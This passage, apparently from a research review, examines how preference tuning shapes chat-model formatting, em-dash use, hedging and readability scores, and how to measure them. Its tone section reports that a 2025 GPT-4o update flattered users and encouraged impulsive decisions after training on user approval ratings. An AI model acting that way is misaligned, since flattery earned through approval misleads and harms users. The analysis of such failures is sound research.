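| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
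| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Nearly all the judges favoured bold text, but they disagreed sharply about emojis, so preference-tuned models would not all acquire the same format biases. The figures for lists are harder to interpret, because sentences written for a list may read badly once the list markers are removed, and a judge could then reasonably prefer the original list.

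Zhang and colleagues then showed how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started with 71,600 comparisons and removed every one that contained the formatting in question. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
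| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

This probably overstates the danger in ordinary data. The researchers had removed all other evidence about formatting, so the reward model learned about it only from pairs that agreed completely. In real preference data, the plain answer wins many comparisons. But some kinds of formatting are rare there, and for those a few dozen careless or idiosyncratic choices might have a large effect.

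Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the comparison this topic needs, because it started from an SFT model and applied only preference tuning. They trained the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using a reward model they had biased towards bold text and lists. DPO on a fixed set of answers made the model use more of both. PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new answers from the model during training increased them further, probably because both methods kept producing heavily formatted answers to reinforce. PPO's weaker KL penalty, which started at 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO, could also explain part of its larger effect.

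The evidence that preference tuning can increase formatting is stronger than the evidence that it changes vocabulary or grammar. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a bias toward formatting into their reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much formatting OpenAI's labelers encouraged. Preference tuning also increased formatting in a second experiment, which started from the finished Llama 3 Instruct model. This happened even when the reward model was trained on no comparisons with that formatting, so removing formatted answers from the preference data isn't enough to keep formatting stable.

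Em dashes have become the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. Freeburg (2026) proposes in *The Last Fingerprint* that they are left over from Markdown. On this account, models learn from Markdown text that dashes mark boundaries, raters reward the resulting organised style, and RLHF makes that style more common. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and lists but keeps the dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation.

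Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid all Markdown formatting. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

| Model | No restriction | Markdown forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
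| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4o's rate is therefore ordinary, and GPT-4.1's is high but within that range. Freeburg did not test GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4.

The paper mixes these measurements with claims it does not test:

| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Models differ widely in how many dashes they use | Measured in twelve models |
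| Forbidding Markdown removes headings and lists but often leaves dashes | Measured in twelve models |
| Dashes in prose come from Markdown in the training data | Argued |
| Raters prefer text with dashes | Argued, with no test on raters |
| RLHF determines how many dashes a model uses | Argued from differences between companies |

The one before-and-after comparison goes against the idea that tuning adds dashes. Llama 3.1 8B wrote four dashes in 8,186 words as a base model and none in 9,241 words after tuning. Its headings, list items and other Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Freeburg interprets this as tuning suppressing a tendency that it amplifies in other companies' models. Freeburg acknowledges that no result from a tuned model could then count against the theory, since it treats more dashes as amplification and fewer as suppression. The paper also uses "RLHF" for all post-training,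 so its argument about companies doesn't isolate the effect of human comparisons.

Llama's formatting fell in Freeburg's test, but Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 Instruct uses bold and lists heavily. The studies used slightly different versions of the model and different tasks, which may explain the difference. Freeburg asked for essays, while Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark of general instructions, many of which suit a list. A study of formatting should include several kinds of request and report them separately.

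### Tone

Tone is the hardest to measure because the same words can be appropriate in one answer and evasive in another. Counting phrases such as "it depends" shows how often a model hedges, but not whether the hedging is warranted. A better test is to ask questions with one clear answer and count how often the model avoids giving it. To test for flattery, a tester can present the same weak plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model praises it more when it is the user's.

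InstructGPT hedged on the simple question about the cannonball and the pumpkin, and it hedged again when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It wrote that there was "no clear answer", offered several theories from unnamed experts, and concluded that the reasons were up to the individual. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the instruction to reward humility partly caused the hedging, but they thought the model accepted the absurd premise because few of its training prompts contained false premises.

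The researchers did not test either explanation. A proper test would compare the SFT and PPO models on the same simple questions, or train two reward models on comparisons from labelers with different instructions. PPO may not be necessary for hedging, since text-davinci-002 hedged about whether bugs are real after SFT alone. Labelers may still have been responsible, because if they gave top marks to cautious answers, the model would have learned to hedge by imitating those answers.

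People do not generally reward hedging. Hosking and colleagues' annotators preferred assertive answers, and uncertain answers lost more often in the HH-RLHF dataset. If InstructGPT's hedging came from the comparisons at all, it is therefore more likely to reflect OpenAI's instructions to labelers than a general preference for caution. Labelers with different instructions could have trained a model that sounded overconfident.

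The most prominent case in which users' approval may have encouraged a model's tone is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began returning everyone to the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. Researchers who use GPT-4o text copied from ChatGPT should check whether it dates from that period.

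OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer post a few days later, it said the update had added an extra reward in reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

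The post also describes GPT-4o's training more clearly than its system card does. For each update, OpenAI starts with a pretrained model, applies SFT on answers written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI does not name the algorithm or say how much of the reward comes from labelers' comparisons.

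OpenAI's account of the episode does not establish that human feedback makes models flatter people. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that reward mattered. The feedback also differs from the comparisons used for InstructGPT. A thumbs-up comes from the user who received the answer and may enjoy the praise, while a labeler follows written instructions to judge an answer to somebody else's question.

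OpenAI's checks before the release also had a weakness that other developers could easily repeat. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but such trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned to earn users' approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will probably count the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI released the update because the results from users were positive.

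## Measuring the readability of chat model text

Most published claims that ChatGPT is hard or easy to read are based on two formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level. Both use only average sentence length and average syllables per word. Tuned models tend to use nominalizations, which are long words and so make a text score as harder to read. Flattery and a confident tone have no direct effect on the score.

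### The two Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch, who campaigned for plain English, published Reading Ease in 1948. *Classroom AI* (2026), a project on models that write for particular school grades, gives the formulas as:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Grade Level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means the text is easier to read. Scores in the 60s count as plain English, and scores from 30 to 50 as difficult. Grade Level scores match years of American schooling, so a score of 6 corresponds to children of about eleven and 12 to the last year of high school.

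The grade formula comes from the US Navy, which wanted manuals that its recruits could follow. For *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. Every fifth word was missing, and the readers had to fill the gaps. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half of the people who read at that level filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The formula's weights come from a regression that predicted these grades from sentence length and word length.

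Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but their new formula did worse on the 18 passages. It missed the measured grade level by 2.1 grades on average and came within one grade on only five passages. It gives 11.8 for a passage about rope construction that measured 16.1, and 9.3 for one about when to salute that measured 5.8.

Here are two invented texts of 100 words, with three ways of changing the second one's counts:

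| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 100 | 8 | 140 | 75.7 | 5.8 |
| Technical | 100 | 5 | 170 | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| Technical, pasted twice | 200 | 10 | 340 | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| Technical, list items run together | 100 | 2 | 170 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Technical, four list numbers counted as sentences | 104 | 9 | 174 | 53.6 | 8.7 |

The technical text scores 6.5 grades higher than the plain one. Its longer sentences account for about 2.9 of those grades and its longer words for about 3.5. Repeating the text doubles every count but leaves the average sentence length and average word length the same, so length alone doesn't raise the score. RLHF could therefore double the length of a model's answers without changing their scores.

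The last two rows contain the same prose as the second row. If the items in a list have no full stops, a program may treat the whole list as one sentence, which doubles the grade. If it instead counts "1." and "2." as one-word sentences, the grade falls by more than three. This is a serious problem because chat models write many lists.

Because the two formulas share the same two averages, anyone can recover those averages from a study that reports both scores:

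words per sentence = 4.025 × Grade + 0.561 × Ease − 53.4

syllables per word = 3.085 − 0.0483 × Grade − 0.0186 × Ease

This works for single texts and mean scores, and approximately for medians. It shows which component produced a difference and sometimes reveals scoring errors.

### Errors from lists and headings

*A Study of Orthopedic Patient Leaflets and Readability of AI-Generated Text* reports an average grade level of 1.1 for official leaflets on foot and ankle surgery and 11.7 for ChatGPT's text. The leaflets' two readability scores imply an average sentence of fewer than three words, which is implausible for a leaflet about hindfoot fusion. The program probably counted line breaks or stray punctuation as the ends of sentences, which would make the leaflets seem easier to read than they are.

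*Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* (Mac, Ayre et al., 2022) measured how common such errors are by running ten health web pages through eight calculators, first unedited and then with incomplete sentences and mid-sentence full stops removed. On the unedited pages, scores from the same formula differed by up to 12.9 grades between calculators. Flesch–Kincaid grades for a page on diabetes risk factors ranged from 9.9 to 20.4 before cleaning and from 11.0 to 12.2 after. For half of the pages, however, cleaning removed more than 20% of the text.

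Researchers handle lists in different ways when they measure readability. The editor described in *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information* treats each bullet point as a sentence even without a full stop, and by default ignores web addresses and any bullet or heading of fewer than four words. *Assessment of the Readability and Quality of Online Patient Education Material* scores each document twice, once with every bullet as its own sentence and once with all the bullets as one sentence, and averages the results. The average is somewhat arbitrary, but the gap between the two scores is a useful measure of how much layout affects the result. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, the researchers removed bullets, emojis and Markdown symbols from chatbot answers but kept the headings. They note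 that they did not compare raw with cleaned scores. Removing bullets without adding full stops can turn a list into one long sentence.

### What the formulas leave out

Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change either formula's score. Short rare words also score as easy, so "luff the jib" counts as simpler than "open the umbrella". Other formulas address some of these problems. Dale–Chall checks words against a list of 3,000 that American ten-year-olds generally know. SMOG and Gunning Fog count words of three or more syllables, and Coleman–Liau counts letters.

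Cohesion, the way sentences connect, needs other tools. *Text and Audio Simplification* (2024) mentions Coh-Metrix, a program that computes a wide range of text measures, and reports separate tests of vocabulary, grammar and cohesion features. Splitting "The pump failed because the seal was dry" into two sentences and dropping "because" lowers the grade level a readability formula gives, but leaves the reader to work out the cause. The paper warns that no automatic measure can replace a study with users.

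Traditional readability formulas agree poorly with people's judgements. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Flesch–Kincaid grades correlated at only 0.16 with human readability ratings, and six of the eight traditional formulas were below 0.3. Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau had the highest correlations of the eight, but all five language models tested as judges had higher ones. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, analysed 897 human judgements and found that a text's topic and information content strongly affected how readable people thought it was. Four model-based measures took the top four places on all five datasets, while the best traditional formula had an average rank of 8.6. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, also found generally weak correlations with human judgements for simplified texts.

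The newer measures match people's judgements of readability better than the old formulas do, but they predict reading times no better. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found this by using eye movements to test how well each measure predicts the way simplifying a text eases reading. The paper also explains that comprehension tests are not conclusive, because the results depend on how hard the questions are and a reader may struggle with a text but still answer correctly.

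Patients can find answers clear even when a readability formula rates them as difficult. Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*, had urology patients in Germany talk to a voice chatbot based on GPT-4. Its answers in 231 conversations averaged 43.1 on the German version of Reading Ease, which counts as difficult. Yet 90.5% of the patients agreed that they understood the technical language, and 82.7% that the wording was clear. The scores did not correlate with these ratings, but so many patients agreed that the ratings varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The researchers also did not test what the patients had understood.

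*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* tested how well participants understood medical reports. They answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading reports that ChatGPT had simplified, compared with 62.2% after reading the originals. The gain was about 27 percentage points for discharge summaries and MRI reports, but only 10 for pathology reports, where it was not statistically significant.

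The formulas are therefore a weak guide to whether a particular answer is clear. They can still show reproducibly whether a model's sentences or words have become longer, and the following results are best read as measures of that change.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

Srinivasan, Samaan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models and bariatric surgery patient education*, collected 66 frequently asked questions about weight-loss surgery, along with the answers published by five hospitals and a professional society. They put each question once to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the 24 May 2023 version of ChatGPT, and to Google's chatbot Bard, then asked in the same chat, "Can you explain that in simpler terms?" The last two columns below are calculated from the mean scores.

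| Source | Reading Ease | Grade | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals and society | 48.1 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 1.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4 | 42.7 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 1.72 |
| Bard | 56.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 | 1.57 |
| GPT-3.5, simplified | 53.2 | 9.6 | 15.1 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4, simplified | 74.0 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 1.41 |
| Bard, simplified | 62.8 | 8.5 | 16.1 | 1.51 |

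GPT-4's first answers scored 1.8 grades easier than GPT-3.5's. Sentence length hardly differed among the first four sources, so nearly all of the variation came from vocabulary. Longer words account for 2.2 of the 2.6 grades between GPT-3.5 and the official answers. GPT-4 was not significantly harder than the official answers by grade, although it was by Reading Ease. (The paper's text says at one point that GPT-4's first answers were easier than Bard's, but the scores show the opposite.)

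Yan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Walking forward or on hold*, found the reverse. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 13 questions about strokes, aneurysms and related problems on the ChatGPT website, three times each. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and GPT-3.5's 191. GPT-4 scored 6.2 points lower on Reading Ease and 0.64 grades higher (14.2 against 13.6), while Gunning Fog showed no significant difference. Together, the Reading Ease and grade differences imply that GPT-4's sentences were about one word shorter and its words slightly longer.

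The result is fragile. GPT-4 had the higher grade on 11 of the 13 questions, but "What is aspirin?" alone accounts for over a third of the total difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in grade, recalculated from the published scores, runs from 0.05 to 1.23. The paper gives the lower limit as 0.48, apparently a misprint.

Both teams used online calculators, readabilityformulas.com for the surgery questions and WebFX for the neurosurgical ones. Mac and colleagues found that the two tools gave the unedited diabetes page a grade of 19.6, while a hand count of the cleaned text gave 11.9. Srinivasan and colleagues removed the symbols for bold type but left list markers in. If one model used more lists, scoring error could account for part of either result.

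Two orthopaedic studies found no significant difference in reading grade between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Assessment of Quality and Readability of Information Provided by ChatGPT*, on knee ligament injuries, reports average grades of 18.1 for GPT-3.5 and 17.9 for GPT-4. *Assessment of the Quality and Readability of Information Provided by ChatGPT*, on injections of platelet-rich plasma for osteoarthritis, reports 17.2 and 16.4. By Reading Ease score, GPT-4's answers were harder to read than GPT-3.5's in the ligament study (28 against 32) and easier in the other (27 against 19). Individual answers in the ligament study reached grades of 28 and 32, which suggests that the readability program counted some lists as single sentences.

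*Assessing the Quality and Reliability of ChatGPT's Responses to Radiotherapy-Related Patient Queries* reports word and sentence counts alongside readability scores. On the first question, GPT-3.5 wrote 332 words in 22 sentences and GPT-4 wrote 378 words in 25 sentences. Both averaged 15.1 words per sentence, so GPT-4's higher grade level (12.5 against 12.1) comes from longer words.

There is no consistent evidence that GPT-4 writes either more simply or less simply than GPT-3.5 by default. Even a consistent difference would not have isolated the effect of RLHF, because both models were trained with it.

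GPT-4 seems better than GPT-3.5 at simplifying text when asked. In *Empowering inclusivity*, both models rewrote 27 official answers about living kidney donation, which originally averaged a grade 9.6 reading level. GPT-3.5 lowered the answer on why living donation is important from grade 10.7 to 8.4, and GPT-4 lowered it to 5.3.

### Chat models against human writers

Studies most often compare chat model text with leaflets or web pages from hospitals and professional societies. For knee replacement, *Comparing the Quality and Readability of ChatGPT-4-Generated vs. Human-Generated Patient Education Materials* compares only five texts of each kind. *Enhancing Patient Education with AI* compares GPT-4o's text with the American Academy of Ophthalmology's, and *Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management* uses evidence-based answers as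 the comparison. The largest of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Professional Society Patient Education Materials*, has 25 pairs of texts in each of four specialties. The breast surgery figures come from *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*. All grades below are Flesch–Kincaid grades.

| Topic | Chat model's grade | Human text's grade |
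| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee replacement (GPT-4) | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| Eye conditions (GPT-4o) | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | 12.6 | 11.5 (not significant) |
| Four specialties: gastroenterology | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Four specialties: surgery | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Four specialties: anaesthesiology | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Four specialties: ophthalmology | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Breast surgery | 10.0 | 10.8 |

In the two sets of ophthalmology texts, the model and human texts differ in reading grade in opposite directions, by 3.3 grades in one set and 2.0 in the other. The shared subject can't explain this. More likely causes are the prompt, the model version and the choice of human texts, which may have been written to a target grade.

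In the breast surgery study, ChatGPT's text was easier than the websites' by Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level but harder by Flesch Reading Ease (42.9 against 51.2). The scores imply that ChatGPT wrote about 11 words per sentence with 1.81 syllables per word, and the websites about 19 words with 1.61 syllables. An extra tenth of a syllable per word counts as much as eight extra words per sentence in Reading Ease, but only as much as three in Grade Level. A text with short sentences and long words can therefore score as easier on one formula and harder on the other. Short list items made of medical terms would produce this pattern.

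Human writing also varies more in reading level. The standard deviation of the official answers on weight-loss surgery was 3.8 grades, compared with 2.3 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for GPT-4. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) shows the same narrowing outside medicine. When language models regenerated texts from three sources, the spread of Flesch–Kincaid grades shrank for all three, and fewer texts were very hard. The average grade rose for news and Wikipedia and fell for ELI5, a forum where people explain things in simple terms. If models move every text towards a middle level, their writing will look harder than human writing in some genres and easier in others.

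Readability can differ as much between different companies' models as between models and people. A meta-analysis, *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication*, found that text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 10 points lower on Reading Ease than text from Bard and its successor Gemini.

### Asking for a school grade

The American Medical Association recommends that patient materials be written at a sixth-grade level, so many researchers have asked chat models to write at that level. ChatGPT's text on breast surgery fell from grade 10.0 to 5.8, almost on target. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, GPT-4o's text fell only from 11.7 to 10.5 after the same request. In *Evaluating the Readability of Pediatric Neurocutaneous Syndromes–Related Patient Education Material*, GPT-4's text fell from 15.4 to 9.5, but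 these figures are averages of eight readability formulas.

Whether a model's text meets a requested reading level can depend on the formula used to measure it. *GPT-4 generates accurate and readable patient education materials* reports that GPT-4's versions of cancer leaflets scored 6.1 on Flesch–Kincaid, down from 11.6. The same versions still scored 11.7 on Coleman–Liau. A request for "sixth grade" doesn't specify a formula, and text with shortened sentences that keeps words such as "chemotherapy" will meet the target on some formulas and not others.

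In the broadest test, *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 533 public health questions. They asked for answers at a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6 with no medical terms. Most models wrote more simply than requested. GPT-4 averaged between 4.1 and 4.9 depending on question type, and GPT-4o between 4.3 and 5.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the target, at 7.7 to 9.4. The ban on medical terms may have lowered grades more than the grade target alone would have.

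The researchers also asked four open models to write answers at grade levels 6, 9, 12 and 15. The answers tended to get harder to read as the target rose, but the rank correlations were only 0.34 to 0.57, and the answers fell further below the target at the higher levels. When asked to sort finished answers by reading level, the models did badly on high school and college text.

When a model is asked to change a text's reading level, it also changes other properties of the text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite 64 texts with instructions such as making them slightly harder to read or much longer. They measured how each rewrite changed the text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Their side-effect score is 0 if the text changed only in the requested direction and 1 if none of the change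 was in that direction. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718, and OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 showed similar trends. If a simplified answer is also shorter and less formal, readers who prefer it may be responding to any of the three changes.

Simplifying an answer can also remove content. A surgeon compared original and simplified answers about weight-loss surgery and judged 92.4% of the simplified ones from each OpenAI model to be as comprehensive as the originals, but rated 34.8% of Bard's as less comprehensive. Bard's text had become only 1.3 grade levels easier, so answers can lose content even when their readability score changes little.

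### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still write above a sixth-grade reading level unless asked to write more simply. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* scored answers to 20 questions about postpartum depression. ChatGPT-5 averaged grade 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 14.8. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports median grades of 8.1 for ChatGPT 5.5, 9.1 for Perplexity, 11.1 for Copilot and 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a wrist injury.

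ChatGPT 5.5 scored four grades easier than ChatGPT 5, but the two versions answered different questions, so the scores don't show that ChatGPT became that much easier to read. *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury* asked mostly specialist questions about a side effect of cancer drugs, and ChatGPT's answers had a median grade level of 15.9 and a Reading Ease score below zero. These scores imply sentences of only about eight words, with an average of 2.4 syllables per word. OpenAI said that an update made GPT-5.5 Instant "easier to read", which could be true, but testing it requires asking the same questions before and after the update.

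### A procedure for scoring answers

These steps avoid most of the problems above. They apply equally to comparing two chat models, two training stages of one model, or a model and human writers.

1. Choose questions that real readers ask, and fix the exact wording. Decide in advance whether the prompt names a reader or a grade, and analyse the two kinds separately. In the data from Yan and colleagues, the difference between the models had a standard deviation of about one grade across questions. At that level of variation, it takes roughly 60 questions to estimate an average difference to within a quarter of a grade.
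2. Fix the snapshot, system prompt and temperature, and start a new chat for each question. Sample every prompt several times, then average the samples for each question before comparing models.
3. Save the raw output and make a cleaned copy. Remove Markdown symbols, list numbers and web addresses, put a full stop after each list item, and leave out headings and items of fewer than four words. Clean the human text by the same rules, and report how much text this removes.
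4. Score the cleaned copy with one program throughout, and check a few texts by hand. Then score it again with each list as a single sentence. If the direction of the result changes, the finding is about layout.
5. Report words per answer, words per sentence and syllables per word separately, with the Flesch scores beside them. Add a measure of word familiarity such as Dale–Chall.
6. For a claim about understanding, give the texts to the intended readers. Ask them questions that they can't answer from general knowledge, and record how long they read as well as how many answers they get right.

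## Deciding whether RLHF caused a difference in readability

Papers sometimes attribute a readability result to RLHF without comparing the same model before and after RLHF. *Flesch or Fumble?* (2023) tested how well six instruction-tuned models could write stories for second-grade readers, and attributed one model's performance to RLHF. But different models usually also differ in size, pretraining text and the example answers they were trained on, and any of these could explain the result.

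RLHF caused a difference in readability if the same model would have written answers that were easier or harder to read, given the same prompts, had its developers stopped after SFT. The right baseline is therefore the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. Some papers use "RLHF" for everything after pretraining. Claims about RLHF in that broader sense need the base model as their baseline, and even a well-supported result wouldn't show that labelers' comparisons had any effect.

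### How RLHF could make text easier or harder

The training could affect readability in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

| Possible cause | Effect on the reader | Effect on the Flesch–Kincaid grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelers follow instructions to reward clear language | Easier | Lower |
| The model imitates plain demonstrations | Easier | Lower |
| Labelers like detail | Easier if the detail explains something, harder if it buries the main point | Little direct effect |
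| Labelers like careful qualification | Usually harder | Higher, through longer sentences |
| Labelers take formal or technical words as a sign of expertise | Harder | Higher, through longer words |
| Labelers like headings and lists | Often easier | Higher or lower, depending on how the program counts list items |

The model learns to imitate demonstrations during SFT, so this imitation can't explain a difference between the SFT model and the RLHF model. Formatting also complicates the comparison, because a list may help a reader find the right step and still distort the readability score.

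The evidence on whether labelers prefer complex answers is mixed. Hosking and colleagues' annotators gave higher scores to more complex answers. But in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with written reasons for each preference, only 0.6% of the explanations used words about complexity, compared with 4.0% for verbosity and 3.5% for coherence. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that complexity barely affects preferences, which may be too strong, because the analysis covered only the 500 most frequent keywords and technical vocabulary can impress people without their noticing.

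Whether RLHF makes text easier or harder to read may also depend on who judges it. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of people's preferences in creative writing, non-experts favoured texts with rich language that were still easy to read by the SMOG formula. Training a model on such readers' judgements of stories might therefore make its writing easier to read, while training it on specialists' judgements of technical answers might not.

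Even a very slight preference could matter. Suppose a model's answers to one prompt vary in reading grade along a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by k for each extra grade. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy multiplies this curve by an exponential, which moves its centre without changing its width:

change in average grade = k × s² / β

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed by 1.09 grades on average, which implies that a realistic value of s is about 1. If labelers choose the harder of two answers one grade apart 51% of the time, k is 0.04. The average grade then rises by 2.0 with InstructGPT's KL penalty of 0.02, or by 0.8 with a penalty of 0.05. If labelers instead choose the easier answer 51% of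 the time, the average falls by the same amounts.

Real training would probably change the grade less, because PPO only approximates the ideal policy and people who like slightly harder text may dislike much harder text. But the calculation shows that a one-point preference in either direction could make the model's text easier or harder to read, so guessing from the labelers' instructions is unreliable.

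### Studies that compare training stages

Xu and Zubiaga come closest to the comparison needed here, as they compare LLaMA-7B before SFT, after SFT and after PPO. They write that readability "significantly improved after SFT" and that RLHF improved it further, with more information and structured sentences. But this was their impression from reading the outputs, and they did not calculate a readability score or test readers. Their "sentence length" figures are for whole answers, so these figures don't show that RLHF lengthened sentences.

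The answers they published about soil for a cactus are short enough to score by hand:

| Version | Words | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6 | 6.0 | 1.67 | 6.4 |
| SFT | 35 | 17.5 | 1.69 | 11.1 |
| PPO | 85 | 21.3 | 1.53 | 10.7 |

The PPO answer has longer sentences and shorter words than the SFT answer, and the two differences nearly cancel out in the grade. These figures count the syllables in "6.5" and "7.5" as spoken. If a program counts each number as one syllable, the order reverses, with the SFT answer at 9.4 and the PPO answer at 10.1. The base model's answer has by far the lowest grade, but it says only that sandy soil is suitable.

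One question can't show whether RLHF caused a difference in readability, but the same calculation on many answers could. Xu and Zubiaga used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already released and tested them on 805 instructions, so anyone with a suitable computer could generate those answers again and score their readability.

Go and colleagues studied how optimisation affects readability, although they used best-of-N sampling rather than reinforcement learning. A language model rated each candidate answer on several qualities, and they kept the answer with the highest weighted sum of ratings. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers' readability rating rose, but less than their rating for sufficient detail. This evidence suggests that optimisation improves detail more than readability, without making answers harder to read.

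The weights behind this result depend on which model did the rating:

| Quality | Weight with GPT-3.5 as rater | Weight with Flan-T5 as rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Easy to read and not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |

A weight of 0.184 means that people would choose an answer rated one standard deviation more readable about 55% of the time, with the other ratings equal. The ratings for readability and "easy to understand" measure nearly the same thing, so the regression can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and their sum is more informative than either weight alone. The sum is 0.253 for GPT-3.5 and 0.004 for Flan-T5, so neither suggests that people wanted harder text, even though Flan-T5's readability weight is −0.120.

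The readability ratings also seem to have measured more than readability. GPT-3.5 rated the readability of a correct statement about the Mona Lisa 0.88 standard deviations above average, but rated an equally simple sentence crediting the painting to Bernini 1.04 below average. The one-word answer "Manager", to a question about why someone was a bad chief executive, scored 1.68 below average despite being very easy to read. Some of the rise in "readability" may therefore have been a rise in accuracy or relevance.

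Newer open models let researchers follow more training stages. Qiu and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, another set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and included the Flesch–Kincaid grade among their 25 measures. However, they were studying how similar models are, so their results describe the difference in grade between pairs of answers. If training made both models' answers two grades harder to read, that difference would stay the same. Their published code and data could be a quick starting point for calculating the average grades.

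They did find that many differences in formatting and in stock opening and closing phrases became pronounced during SFT, and that later stages strengthened some and weakened others. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that habits Tülu 3 models learned in SFT generally survived DPO and reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers could not find a simple rule to predict which. If reading level behaves like these habits, the direction in which it changes in one model may not reliably predict the direction in another.

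Two medical projects report readability scores for models with further training. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), a version of Llama 3.2 trained with PPO had a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade, meaning easier text, than the version with only supervised fine-tuning. However, the reward for a patient chatbot may have been very different from one based on general labelers' preferences. *Empathy by Design* (2025) gives a grade of 11.97 for a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO, and 13.64 for one that looked up documents before answering. It omits the scores for the supervised fine-tuned model, so the effect of DPO on readability is unknown.

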